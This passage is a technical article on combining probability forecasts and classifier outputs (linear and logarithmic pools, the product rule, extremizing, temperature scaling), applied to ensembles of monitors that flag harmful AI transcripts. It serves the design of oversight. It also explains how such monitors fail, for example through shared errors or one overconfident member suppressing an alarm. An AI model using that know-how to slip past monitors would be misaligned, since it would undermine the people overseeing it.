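Both learned rules beat every individual model and every classical pool, including the log-odds average, which did worse than the median. But only the logistic regression beat always forecasting 0.5. The models were badly overconfident on these questions, so a rule could gain a lot by moving their forecasts towards 0.5. Overconfidence also explains why the log-odds average, which gives extreme forecasts more influence, did worse than the arithmetic mean. For the ten models that Douven reached through cloud services, the log-odds average scored 0.360 and the arithmetic mean 0.312 (lower is better).

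Besides hedging, the learned rules could somewhat separate true statements from false ones. Logistic regression ranked a random true statement above a random false one 63% of the time and the neural network 66%, while the arithmetic mean did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. The neural network beat the mean on 62 of the 94 questions. Logistic regression beat it on only 46, and its lower average came from large gains on a few questions.

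Douven's logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the probabilities themselves and passes it through the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This makes it neither a linear nor a logarithmic pool. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, but negative weights can't push the result below 0 or above 1. As with the linear pool, no single model can veto an outcome by reporting an extreme probability.

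Negative weights can make sense if models share a bias. Suppose one model's forecasts reflect real evidence plus a bias toward "yes", and another's reflect only the bias. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the evidence. Douven found that the size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) but hardly at all to its own accuracy. A search for a simple formula that imitates the neural network produced one with only two models, the logistic function of Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's. It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, although about half of them were among the data used to find it. Because the difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, the formula can only return values between 0.27 and 0.73, so it would be useless for flagging a rare harm.

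It is unclear how reliable the individual weights are. Fifteen weights are a lot to estimate from 160 questions when many of the models make similar errors. Some models may also have seen the answers to the training questions, which resolved before September 2025, so the weights may partly reflect which models recalled the answers. Douven considers this a disadvantage that the learned rules overcame, but does not settle whether other training data would give the same weights.

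### Which forecasts are worth adding

Other studies of LLM forecasts have mostly used a simple pooling rule and varied the members of the pool. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people.

Aitchison and colleagues asked how to divide five forecasts among five models, using a linear pool on 113 questions. The best division took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) also found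 that the composition of a group of models can matter more than its size, but that choosing the most dissimilar models did not consistently help. Adding models also made little difference in Peng and colleagues' study, where the learned linear rule matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

Pooling helped little in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) combined models' evaluations using several standard rules, most of them based on rankings. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual results, and an ensemble of all 20 models did worse. Combining Gemini 2.5 Pro with only GPT-5 Mini, which was nearly as good alone, raised the correlation to 0.77, but the difference was not statistically significant.

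*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a supervising language model, rather than a fixed formula, to reconcile conflicting forecasts of the same event. A separate statistical step then corrects the calibration. Because the steps are separate, researchers can check whether a gain comes from combining the forecasts or from rescaling them. The learned linear weights of Peng and colleagues do both at once.

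## Overlapping evidence and calibration

When several monitors agree, an operator's confidence should depend on how much of their evidence is the same. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one flip land heads, and each gives tomorrow's flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. The reports are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both.

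### The product rule

Suppose that m monitors start from the same base rate, with log-odds ℓ_0, and that each updates correctly on its own evidence. Monitor i's log-odds are then

ℓ_i = ℓ_0 + e_i

where e_i is the strength of its evidence: the logarithm of how many times likelier that evidence is on a harmful transcript than on a harmless one. Evidence is independent given the truth if, for someone who already knows whether the transcript is harmful, one monitor's evidence says nothing about another's. In that case the likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

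L = ℓ_0 + e_1 + … + e_m = ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_m − (m−1)ℓ_0

This is the product rule. The subtraction is necessary because each ℓ_i already contains the base rate, so a plain sum would count it m times.

Suppose two calibrated monitors each report 0.3 and the base rate is 1%. The linear and logarithmic pools both return 0.3. Each monitor's log-odds are −0.85 and the base rate's are −4.60, so the product rule gives log-odds of −0.85 − 0.85 + 4.60 = 2.90, or a probability of 0.948. Each monitor's evidence raises the odds of harm by a factor of about 42, from 1 in 99 to 3 in 7. Two independent findings of that strength raise the odds by a factor of about 1,800. If both monitors relied on the same finding, that evidence counts only once and 0.3 is correct.

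Leaving out the base-rate term can make the combined probability too high or too low. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example with a base rate of 0.8 and two reports of 8/9, where the plain sum of log-odds gives 0.985 instead of the correct 0.941. For rare harms, the plain sum is too low. For the two reports of 0.3 it is −1.69, a probability of 0.155, which is lower than either report even though both monitors found strong evidence of harm.

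### Evidence that partly overlaps

Weights on the evidence can express any position between "identical" and "independent":

L = ℓ_0 + w_1(ℓ_1 − ℓ_0) + … + w_m(ℓ_m − ℓ_0)

If the weights sum to 1, the base-rate terms cancel and this is the logarithmic pool. If every weight is 1, it is the product rule. For two flips of the coin, the product rule gives 0.8, slightly more than the correct 0.75, because the flips are independent given the coin's bias but not given tomorrow's result. A total weight of 1.58, between the logarithmic pool's 1 and the product rule's 2, gives 0.75.

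Neyman derives the right weights for a model in which each monitor's evidence is a noisy measurement. The noise follows a normal distribution, and the measurement is centred on one value for harmful transcripts and on its negative for harmless ones. If all m monitors are equally good and the noise of every pair has correlation ρ, Neyman's formula reduces to a total weight of

W = m / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

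For the two reports of 0.3 with a base rate of 1%:

| Correlation of the noise, ρ | Total weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.948 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.802 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.599 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the transcript goes to a reviewer if ρ is below about 0.63. An operator can't estimate ρ from the raw agreement between two monitors, since accurate monitors often agree because both are right. The operator has to measure the correlation separately among harmful transcripts and among harmless ones, which requires labelled data.

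Monitors that read the same transcript don't necessarily have the same evidence in this sense. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) traces differences between people's forecasts to the information each forecaster has and chooses to use. Two people who study the same articles about an election may draw on different parts of them. Likewise, one language model may notice a suspicious command that another misses, which makes its evidence partly private even though both had the whole transcript.

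### Why an average of calibrated probabilities is too cautious

In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are all the same or one has all the weight. The pooled probabilities are too close to the base rate.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example in which two monitors each report either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four combinations are equally common.

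| Reports | Actual frequency of harm | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Each monitor is calibrated. When the first reports 0.25, for example, the frequency of harm is 0 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, which averages to 0.25. But when the linear pool is 0.25, harm never occurs. Although the theorem covers only the linear pool, the logarithmic pool gives the same numbers here, so it is miscalibrated too. Even the product rule isn't extreme enough, because these two monitors provide more information together than independent evidence would.

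A short calculation shows why the linear pool must fail. Let Y be 1 for a harmful transcript and 0 for a harmless one. If a monitor is calibrated, the covariance between its report p_i and Y equals the variance of p_i. The covariance between the pool q and Y is therefore the weighted average of the monitors' variances. For q to be calibrated, its own variance would have to equal that average too. But it is smaller:

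Var(q) = Σ_i w_i Var(p_i) − Σ_(i<j) w_i w_j E[(p_i − p_j)²]

The last term is zero only if all the monitors with positive weight always agree. Otherwise the frequency of harm rises faster than the pool does. In the example, each monitor's variance is 0.0625 and the pool's is half that, so a rise of 0.25 in the pool goes with a rise of 0.5 in the frequency of harm.

More disagreement makes the last term larger. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) accordingly says that linear pools become more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse, and proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging.

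All of this assumes the members are calibrated. If they are overconfident, like the language models in Douven's study, averaging partly offsets their error by producing less extreme probabilities, and making the pool more extreme would undo that benefit.

### Correcting the pool with past cases

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If both are 1, the pooled probability doesn't change. If both are 2, a pooled probability q becomes 3q² − 2q³, which moves 0.75 to 0.84 and 0.25 to 0.16. Unequal parameters can suit a rare harm. With α = 2 and β = 13, the curve raises 0.3 to 0.95 but leaves 0.01 at about 0.01.

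The developer has to estimate α, β and the weights from past cases. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes/no events to forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. The method is harder to extend to a list of categories. If three categories each have a pooled probability of 1/3, transforming each with α = β = 2 gives 0.26, and the three results sum to 0.78 instead of 1. The plain linear pool is still more widely used, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

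Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, start from the logarithmic pool instead. Their rule multiplies the average log-odds by a single factor, a:

L = a(ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_m)/m

Setting a above 1 extremizes the pool, moving it further from 0.5. For example, the logarithmic pool of reports of 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.65, and a = 2 raises it to 0.78. The rule is hard to overfit because a is the only number to estimate.

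They tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post that summarizes the paper, it had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed linear pool, even though the forecasts did not follow the distribution it assumes. Neyman reports that a total weight of 2 performed well in the same study, regardless of the number of forecasters. In Neyman's model, a large crowd should get a total weight of 2 if the correlation between its members' noise is about 0.5. Reading the result as a sign of that correlation is only a rough interpretation, because *a* also corrects for forecasters who are individually too timid.

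Barbara Mellers and colleagues also found in 2014 that extremizing improved averaged forecasts of international events. Mellers co-authored Satopää's paper too, so the two results probably aren't independent. Neyman considers extremized logarithmic pooling a state-of-the-art method but notes that simple averages often beat more sophisticated rules, which tend to overfit.

Correcting a pool with past data can also make it worse. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged a logistic regression and a random forest that predicted credit risk, then fitted a flexible correction curve on separate data. On new cases, the correction worsened the average's log score from 0.52 to 0.75. A correction curve can't recover information lost in averaging. If one monitor is better than the other, reports of 0.25 and 0.75 mean something different from reports of 0.75 and 0.25, but both pairs average 0.5, so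 the curve corrects them to the same value.

### Two reasons to extremize, and when they conflict

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, separate two causes of overcautious averages.

One reason is noise near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the right probability is 0.95, one forecaster's log-odds are too high by 2, and another's are too low by 2. They report 0.993 and 0.72, which average to 0.86. The high forecast can exceed 0.95 by at most 0.05, so the errors don't cancel. They do cancel if the operator averages log-odds, so this reason applies mainly to the linear pool.

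The other cause is that each forecaster knows only part of the available information and is therefore cautious. This caution also affects the average log-odds, and the product rule fully corrects it when the parts are independent given the truth.

When both answers to a question are about equally likely beforehand, correcting the pool for noise and correcting it for partial information both move it away from 0.5. For rare harms, the two corrections can point in opposite directions. Suppose the right probability is 0.018 and two reports are off by +2 and −2 in log-odds. The reports are then 0.119 and 0.002, and their average, 0.061, is more than three times too high. Correcting for noise lowers this average, but correcting for partial information moves it further from the base rate, which is also 0.018 here, and so raises it.

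The starting point matters greatly for monitors A, B and C, whose logarithmic pool is 0.394. Doubling the pool's log-odds, as Satopää's rule does with a = 2, lowers it to 0.30. Doubling the average evidence relative to a base rate of 1.8% raises it to 0.96. A factor that worked for human forecasts of geopolitical questions is therefore unreliable for a monitor of rare harms unless the developer applies it to evidence measured from the base rate.

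### The floor on averaging

Averaging can remove only the errors that members don't share. Suppose that each of m members has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of m variances and m(m−1) covariances, divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/m)

As m grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero but the first doesn't, so the variance never falls below ρσ². As a share of one member's error variance:

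| Correlation of errors | 1 member | 3 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from three monitors to ten reduces the error variance only from 0.73 to 0.64 times that of a single monitor, at more than three times the cost. Replacing one of the three with a monitor that makes different mistakes could easily help more. The formula applies to errors in probabilities for the linear pool and to errors in log-odds for the logarithmic pool. It leaves out any bias that all the monitors share, which averaging doesn't reduce.

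In Neyman's model, the total weight is m/(1 + (m−1)ρ), the reciprocal of the expression in brackets. Ten monitors with a correlation of 0.6 therefore provide only as much evidence as 1.56 independent ones, and their total weight should be 1.56. At that correlation, the total weight should never exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67, however many monitors there are. The correlations measured among LLM judges, covered in a later section, are high enough for this limit to matter.

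### What shared errors do to an extremized pool

Suppose ten monitors each report a probability of 0.3 that a transcript is harmful, with a base rate of 1%, because a harmless test file in the transcript contains text that looks like an exploit. The logarithmic pool is 0.3. The product rule treats the reports as independent evidence and gives odds of about 190 trillion to one that the transcript is harmful. If the correlation between the reports were 0.6, the correct probability would be 0.78. Since the transcript is harmless, the log score (lower is better) is 0.36 for the logarithmic pool, 1.5 for the probability of 0.78 and 33 for the product rule.

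The product rule produces extreme probabilities when monitors agree, and monitors that share an error also agree. Extremizing is therefore most dangerous on transcripts where all the monitors have made the same mistake.

Treating independent evidence as identical is also costly, but less so. For the two monitors that report 0.3, this is how much worse the expected log score is than with the correct probability:

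| Combined probability | Evidence identical (0.3 is correct) | Evidence independent (0.948 is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, total weight 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.599, total weight 1.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 0.948, total weight 2 | 1.47 | 0 |

An operator who doesn't know how much the evidence overlaps can limit the loss in log score by choosing an intermediate weight. But if missing a harmful transcript is much worse than reviewing a harmless one, the operator may reasonably prefer a higher weight or a lower alarm threshold.

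Overconfidence is also a danger, even when the evidence is independent. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* that adding two classifiers' log-probabilities gives the most accurate predictions of any way of combining their outputs, if both are calibrated, their outputs are independent given the true label and all labels are equally common. They also show how one overconfident classifier can dominate the sum. If harmful and harmless cases are equally common and two calibrated monitors report harm probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the product rule gives 0.37. If the second monitor exaggerates its log-odds fivefold, it reports 0.001 instead of 0.2. The product rule then gives 0.002, while the linear pool gives 0.35.

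Kumar and colleagues therefore calibrate each classifier first, with a version of temperature scaling (explained in the next section). Even after calibration, they found that averaging probabilities was slightly more reliable than adding log-probabilities on data unlike the training data, where classifiers often lose their calibration.

### Guarantees when the dependence is unknown

Some researchers look for pooling rules that do tolerably well in the worst case. Chen and colleagues consider two experts who each report a correct probability given their own evidence. They compare a rule's probability with that of an ideal observer who has all the evidence and knows the base rate and how the evidence depends on the truth. The rule's regret is the average squared difference between the two probabilities, which is also how much worse the rule's average Brier score is than the ideal observer's.

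Their rule multiplies each expert's log-odds by the same number and adds the results, without using the base rate. What it guarantees depends on what the operator can assume:

| Assumption about the two experts | Rule | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent given the outcome | Log-odds, total weight 1.03 | 0.0226 |
| Evidence independent given a hidden risk level | Log-odds, total weight 1.17 | 0.0255 |
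| One expert has all the other's evidence | Average that favours the more extreme report | 0.0225 |
| None | Always report 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, even someone who knows everything relevant is uncertain of the outcome. For example, a patient might be in a low-risk or a high-risk group, and the operator doesn't know how high either risk is. Simple averaging has a worst-case regret of 0.0625 in each of the first two rows. The log-odds rule comes close to the best possible, since no rule can have a worst-case regret below 0.0225 in the first row or 0.0234 in the second. Chen and colleagues found the log-odds rule's worst cases by numerical search.

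The log-odds rule's guarantee therefore assumes independent evidence, but it doesn't require a known base rate. Without the base rate, we can't tell how much of each report comes from it, so we can't safely add the reports in full. This is why the rule's total weight is barely above 1, while the product rule's is 2.

The last row shows how little anyone can guarantee without assumptions about dependence. Suppose one monitor sees only whether the user asked an agent to delete some files, and another sees only whether the agent deleted them. The work is faulty if the agent deleted files without a request or ignored a request to delete them. If requests and deletions are independent and each has probability 0.5, both monitors always report 0.5, although their combined observations determine whether the work is faulty. A rule that combines the reports receives the same two numbers whether or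 not the work is faulty, so its regret is at least 0.25 in some such case.

These guarantees are of little use for rare harms. If the base rate is 1%, an operator who ignores the monitors and always reports 0.01 has a regret of at most 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, however dependent the monitors are. That is less than half the bound guaranteed for the log-odds rule. For two reports of 0.3, the rule with a total weight of 1.03 returns 0.29, even if the evidence is independent and the correct probability is 0.948. The monitors are there to find such cases, but at this base rate they are too rare to add much to an average over all transcripts.

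Knowing the base rate helps much more than a better worst-case rule, and an operator can estimate it without labels because a calibrated monitor's average report over many transcripts equals the base rate. Chen and colleagues point out that if the evidence is independent given the outcome, someone who knows how often each expert gives each forecast can recover the base rate, and the regret falls to zero. With unrestricted dependence, the same knowledge leaves the worst-case regret at 0.25.

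The frequencies of combinations of reports can say more. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, assume only that the experts are calibrated. In their example, two weather forecasters cover three periods of equal length:

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster's chance of rain | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second forecaster's chance of rain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
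| Actual frequency of rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from calibration alone. The second forecaster says 2/3 only in the first period, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. The first forecaster says 1/3 in both the first and second periods, so rain must average 1/3 across them, which means it never rains in the second period. Both forecasters still give rain a 1/3 chance in that period, and both pools would return 1/3.

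Calibration usually leaves a range of possible frequencies. Guo and colleagues choose the decisions with the best guaranteed payoff over that range, which can be found by linear programming. If the experts are exactly calibrated, this guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from the best strategy that relies on one expert. The method requires knowing how often each combination of reports occurs, but not the outcomes. An operator could estimate how often each combination occurs from unlabelled transcripts, but would still need labelled ones to check that the monitors are calibrated.

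## Experiments with classifier ensembles

Engineers often train several classifiers for the same task and average their outputs, a combination known as an ensemble. A classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. If member i has logit z_ij for class j, its probability for that class is p_ij = exp(z_ij)/N_i, where N_i is the sum of the exponentials over all classes. The weighted geometric mean for class j is then

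Π_i p_ij^(w_i) = exp(Σ_i w_i z_ij) / Π_i N_i^(w_i)

The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when the pooled probabilities are normalized. Averaging logits is therefore logarithmic pooling, while averaging probabilities is linear pooling. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log-odds.

Whether the linear or logarithmic average does better can depend on the measure. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class given the highest probability is correct, so it ignores how high that probability was. The log score and calibration error depend on the probabilities themselves.

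### A family that contains both pools

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, treat the two pools as members of one family, the normalized generalized means. For m equally weighted members, the mean of order r for class j is

M_j = [(p_1j^r + … + p_mj^r)/m]^(1/r)

Dividing each M_j by their sum over all classes, Z, gives the pooled probabilities. Order 1 is the linear pool. As r approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, so order 0 is the logarithmic pool. Order −1 is the harmonic mean, and the extremes are the minimum and maximum in each class. For monitors A, B and C, which report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.02:

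| Order r | Pooled probability of harm | Log score if harmful |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.167 | 1.79 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0.204 | 1.59 |
| 0 (logarithmic) | 0.394 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.73 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.507 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.68 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 0.479 | 0.74 |

If the transcript is harmful, the monitors' own log scores average 1.51 (lower is better), so the minimum and the harmonic mean score worse than the average monitor. Razafindralambo and colleagues proved that only orders from 0 to 1 always score at least as well as the average member, whatever the members report and whichever class is correct. The guarantee derived earlier for the linear and logarithmic pools covers the two ends of this range.

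The proof first uses Jensen's inequality to show that, for r between 0 and 1, the logarithm of M_j is at least the average of the members' log-probabilities. Normalizing then subtracts ln Z. Z is exactly 1 for the linear pool (r = 1), and generalized means grow with r, so Z is at most 1 for any lower order and subtracting ln Z never lowers the result.

For negative r, the first step can fail when classifiers disagree strongly. Suppose two classifiers give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01. The minimum is 0.01 for the correct class and 0.1 for the other, which normalizes to 0.091 for the correct class. The pooled prediction has a log score of 2.40, compared with an average of 2.36 for the two classifiers.

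For r above 1, the second step fails, and pooling does harm where members agree. Suppose both classifiers give the correct class 0.9, but one splits the rest into 0.03 and 0.07 and the other into 0.07 and 0.03. The maximum for each class is then 0.9, 0.07 and 0.07. These sum to 1.04, so normalizing lowers the correct class to 0.865. The log score is 0.145, worse than the 0.105 that each classifier scores alone. The linear pool would keep the correct class at 0.9, and the logarithmic pool would raise it to 0.908.

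### Images and film reviews

Razafindralambo and colleagues tested the family on three datasets. For each dataset, they trained five ensembles of ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They measured the log score on test data for many values of r.

| Dataset | Task | Best order r |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 1.2 to 1.6 |
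| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions, 7 classes, about two-thirds of images in one | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.6 to 1 |

Every order between 0 and 1 beat the individual networks on all three datasets, while the minimum did worse than the individual networks. Neither linear nor logarithmic pooling was consistently better. On CIFAR-100 the best order was about 1.4, which is outside the guaranteed range but consistent with the theorem, under which orders above 1 can fail but need not. To produce a failure, the researchers copied one CIFAR-100 network and added noise to every logit except that of the correct class. The copies then agreed about the correct class and disagreed about the rest, and the maximum scored worst of all.

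The best orders are probably less precise than they look, because they were chosen on the same test data used to measure the scores. They may also partly reflect the networks' confidence. A higher order usually gives flatter probabilities, which improves the log score of overconfident networks even if it combines their evidence no better. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) repeats a warning that log scores can rank models arbitrarily unless each model's confidence is corrected first. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), ordinary ensembles of separately trained networks moved to first place among several ensemble methods on CIFAR-100 only after calibration, for two network designs. Comparing the two pools by log score would be more informative if researchers calibrated both results first.

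Unequal class sizes may favour the logarithmic pool. In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham found no significant difference between the pools in accuracy or in a ranked measure of calibration when the classes were balanced. When a few classes had most of the examples, averaging logits did better than averaging probabilities if the training method corrected for the imbalance. The low best order on DermaMNIST, where one class dominates, fits this pattern. Harm is also a rare class for most monitors, but a developer whose training method doesn't correct for rarity may not get the same gain.

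### Audio and video classifiers

The pools differ more when the members receive different inputs. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) trained separate audio and video networks on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors expressing emotions. Averaging the logits of one audio and one video network identified 71.1% of the emotions correctly, compared with 58.2% for two audio networks and 62.8% for two video networks.

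They then compared three ways of combining two to eight networks. Averaging logits was the most accurate at every ensemble size, and averaging the networks' unadjusted probabilities was the least. Calibrating the audio and video networks separately before averaging probabilities closed part of the gap. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the number of video networks in an ensemble of eight.

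An invented example shows how the pools can choose different emotions:

| | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio network | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Video network | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Linear pool | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The video network gives anger a probability close to zero and the audio network does the same for sadness, so the logarithmic pool gives fear the highest probability. Tammet and colleagues proved that when two equally weighted monitors answer a yes/no question, the linear and logarithmic pools fall on the same side of 0.5 and so have identical accuracy at that threshold. Part of the logit average's advantage on CREMA-D may come from the dataset having more than two classes.

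The results for calibration were mixed. Burenko and Vetrov measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the probability of the top class, compares that probability with the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. In addition to CREMA-D, they used an artificial two-input version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, in which each network sees a different picture of the same kind of object. For pairs of networks, without any later correction:

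| Pair | Members' errors | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, equal training data | 0.117, 0.117 | 0.024 | 0.121 |
| ImageNet, 3% and 97% of the data | 0.334, 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.216 |
| CREMA-D, all the data | 0.243, 0.141 | 0.032 | 0.101 |
| CREMA-D, video network trained on a third of the data | 0.243, 0.474 | 0.260 | 0.128 |

Averaging logits gave the lower error in every ImageNet comparison. The CREMA-D experiments used six pairings of audio and video networks in ensembles of two and ten, and each method did better in six of the twelve comparisons. Averaging probabilities did better in all four in which the video network was the worse calibrated of the two, with errors of 0.344 or 0.474. Averaging probabilities lowers confidence, which would explain this result if those networks were badly overconfident. The same effect could also explain the second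 row, where averaging probabilities gave a much larger error than the better network had alone.

### How overconfidence becomes weight

In an average of logits, a member with larger logits has more influence. Burenko and Vetrov suggest this is why the method worked for them. Their networks tended to be more confident when they were right, so if only the audio network or only the video network was right, it could outweigh the other.

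The same mechanism does harm when a member is overconfident. If a member's logits are all c times too large, the effect on the pool is the same as multiplying its weight by c. For example, suppose three equally weighted monitors should report 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3, but the third exaggerates its log-odds fourfold and reports 0.03. This has the same effect as reporting 0.3 with four times the weight.

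| | Third monitor reports 0.3 | Third monitor reports 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.61 | 0.40 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the exaggeration prevents the alarm only under the logarithmic pool. A developer can check on labelled cases whether a member's extreme outputs are accurate enough to justify the extra weight that pool gives them.

### Temperature scaling before or after pooling

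The usual correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature τ. The developer chooses τ on held-out labelled data, usually to minimize the log score. A temperature of 4 would restore the third monitor's 0.03 to 0.3. Scaling never changes which class a single model gives the highest probability.

Under the logarithmic pool, dividing member i's logits by a temperature τ_i is the same as dividing its weight by τ_i. If all members have the same temperature, the developer can apply it before or after pooling and get the same result.

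The order does matter for the linear pool. Suppose three monitors report 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2, and the temperature is 2.

| | No scaling | Scale, then pool | Pool, then scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Scaling the monitors' outputs before averaging them moves the linear pool across 0.5. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that scaling can change the ensemble's chosen class only if it is done before averaging.

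A short calculation shows the direction of the change. With C classes and a high temperature, exp(z/τ) is close to 1 + z/τ, so member i's probability for class j is approximately

1/C + (z_ij − z̄_i)/(Cτ)

where z̄_i is its average logit. Averaging these probabilities ranks the classes in the same order as averaging the logits. A high enough temperature therefore makes the linear pool choose the same class as the logarithmic pool, as it did for the three monitors. This may be part of the reason why calibrating the members first brought Burenko and Vetrov's probability averages closer to their logit averages, although they fitted separate temperatures for audio and video.

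*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) recommends averaging the probabilities and then fitting a single temperature, to correct the underconfidence that Ranjan and Gneiting proved for averages of calibrated forecasts. In one test on CIFAR-100, with a training method that tends to leave networks underconfident, averaging raised the calibration error from 4.9% for individual models to 9.1%. On small training sets, fitting the temperature after averaging could halve the calibration error of a standard ensemble.

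This advice suits ensembles of near-identical networks, which are likely to need similar corrections. A single temperature applied after pooling can't undo the influence of one overconfident member. With monitors from several vendors, it makes more sense to calibrate each monitor, pool the results and then check the calibration of the pool. A temperature alone is also the wrong correction for rare harms, because a temperature above 1 moves every yes/no probability towards 0.5. A temperature of 2 turns a report of 0.02 into 0.125, about seven times a base rate of 1.8%. Fitting a constant as well as a slope to the log-odds avoids this.

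### Detectors that combine logits by design

In *HEDGE*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a detector of AI-generated images that takes a weighted average of the logits of five models. They average logits rather than probabilities because, they argue, converting large logits to probabilities squeezes them together near 0 and 1, which can hide how strongly the models disagree. HEDGE came fourth in a 2026 detection competition. Its main results compare the whole system with other detectors, so they don't show whether averaging probabilities would have done worse.

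Wu and colleagues also had to limit the influence of individual models. One of the five, which processes images at higher resolution, occasionally contradicted all the others because of details such as compression marks. This model has a weight of 0.21, so if it gave log-odds of −20 for "fake" while the other four gave +5, the weighted average would be −0.25 and the system would classify the image as real. To prevent this, the system drops the high-resolution model whenever it disagrees with at least three of the others. In this example, a weighted average of the probabilities would have been 0.78 for "fake" even without this rule.

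Three of the models share a design and much of their training, so they may make the same mistake and outweigh the other two in the average. A second rule therefore applies when the high-resolution model and the model with a different design both strongly favour the same answer but the average favours the opposite one. The system then moves the average log-odds by 2.5 towards the answer those two models favour.

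*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2021) combines detectors that look for people and vehicles in ordinary and thermal camera images by adding their logits instead of averaging them. For example, the ordinary camera's detector might give one person 0.8 and the thermal camera's detector 0.7, while only the ordinary camera's detector finds a second person, with 0.85. Averaging the scores gives the first person 0.75 and ranks them below the second. Adding the logits with equal starting odds (the product rule) gives the first person 0.90, so the person found by both detectors ranks first. In the paper's experiments, averaging scores did worse than keeping the higher one.

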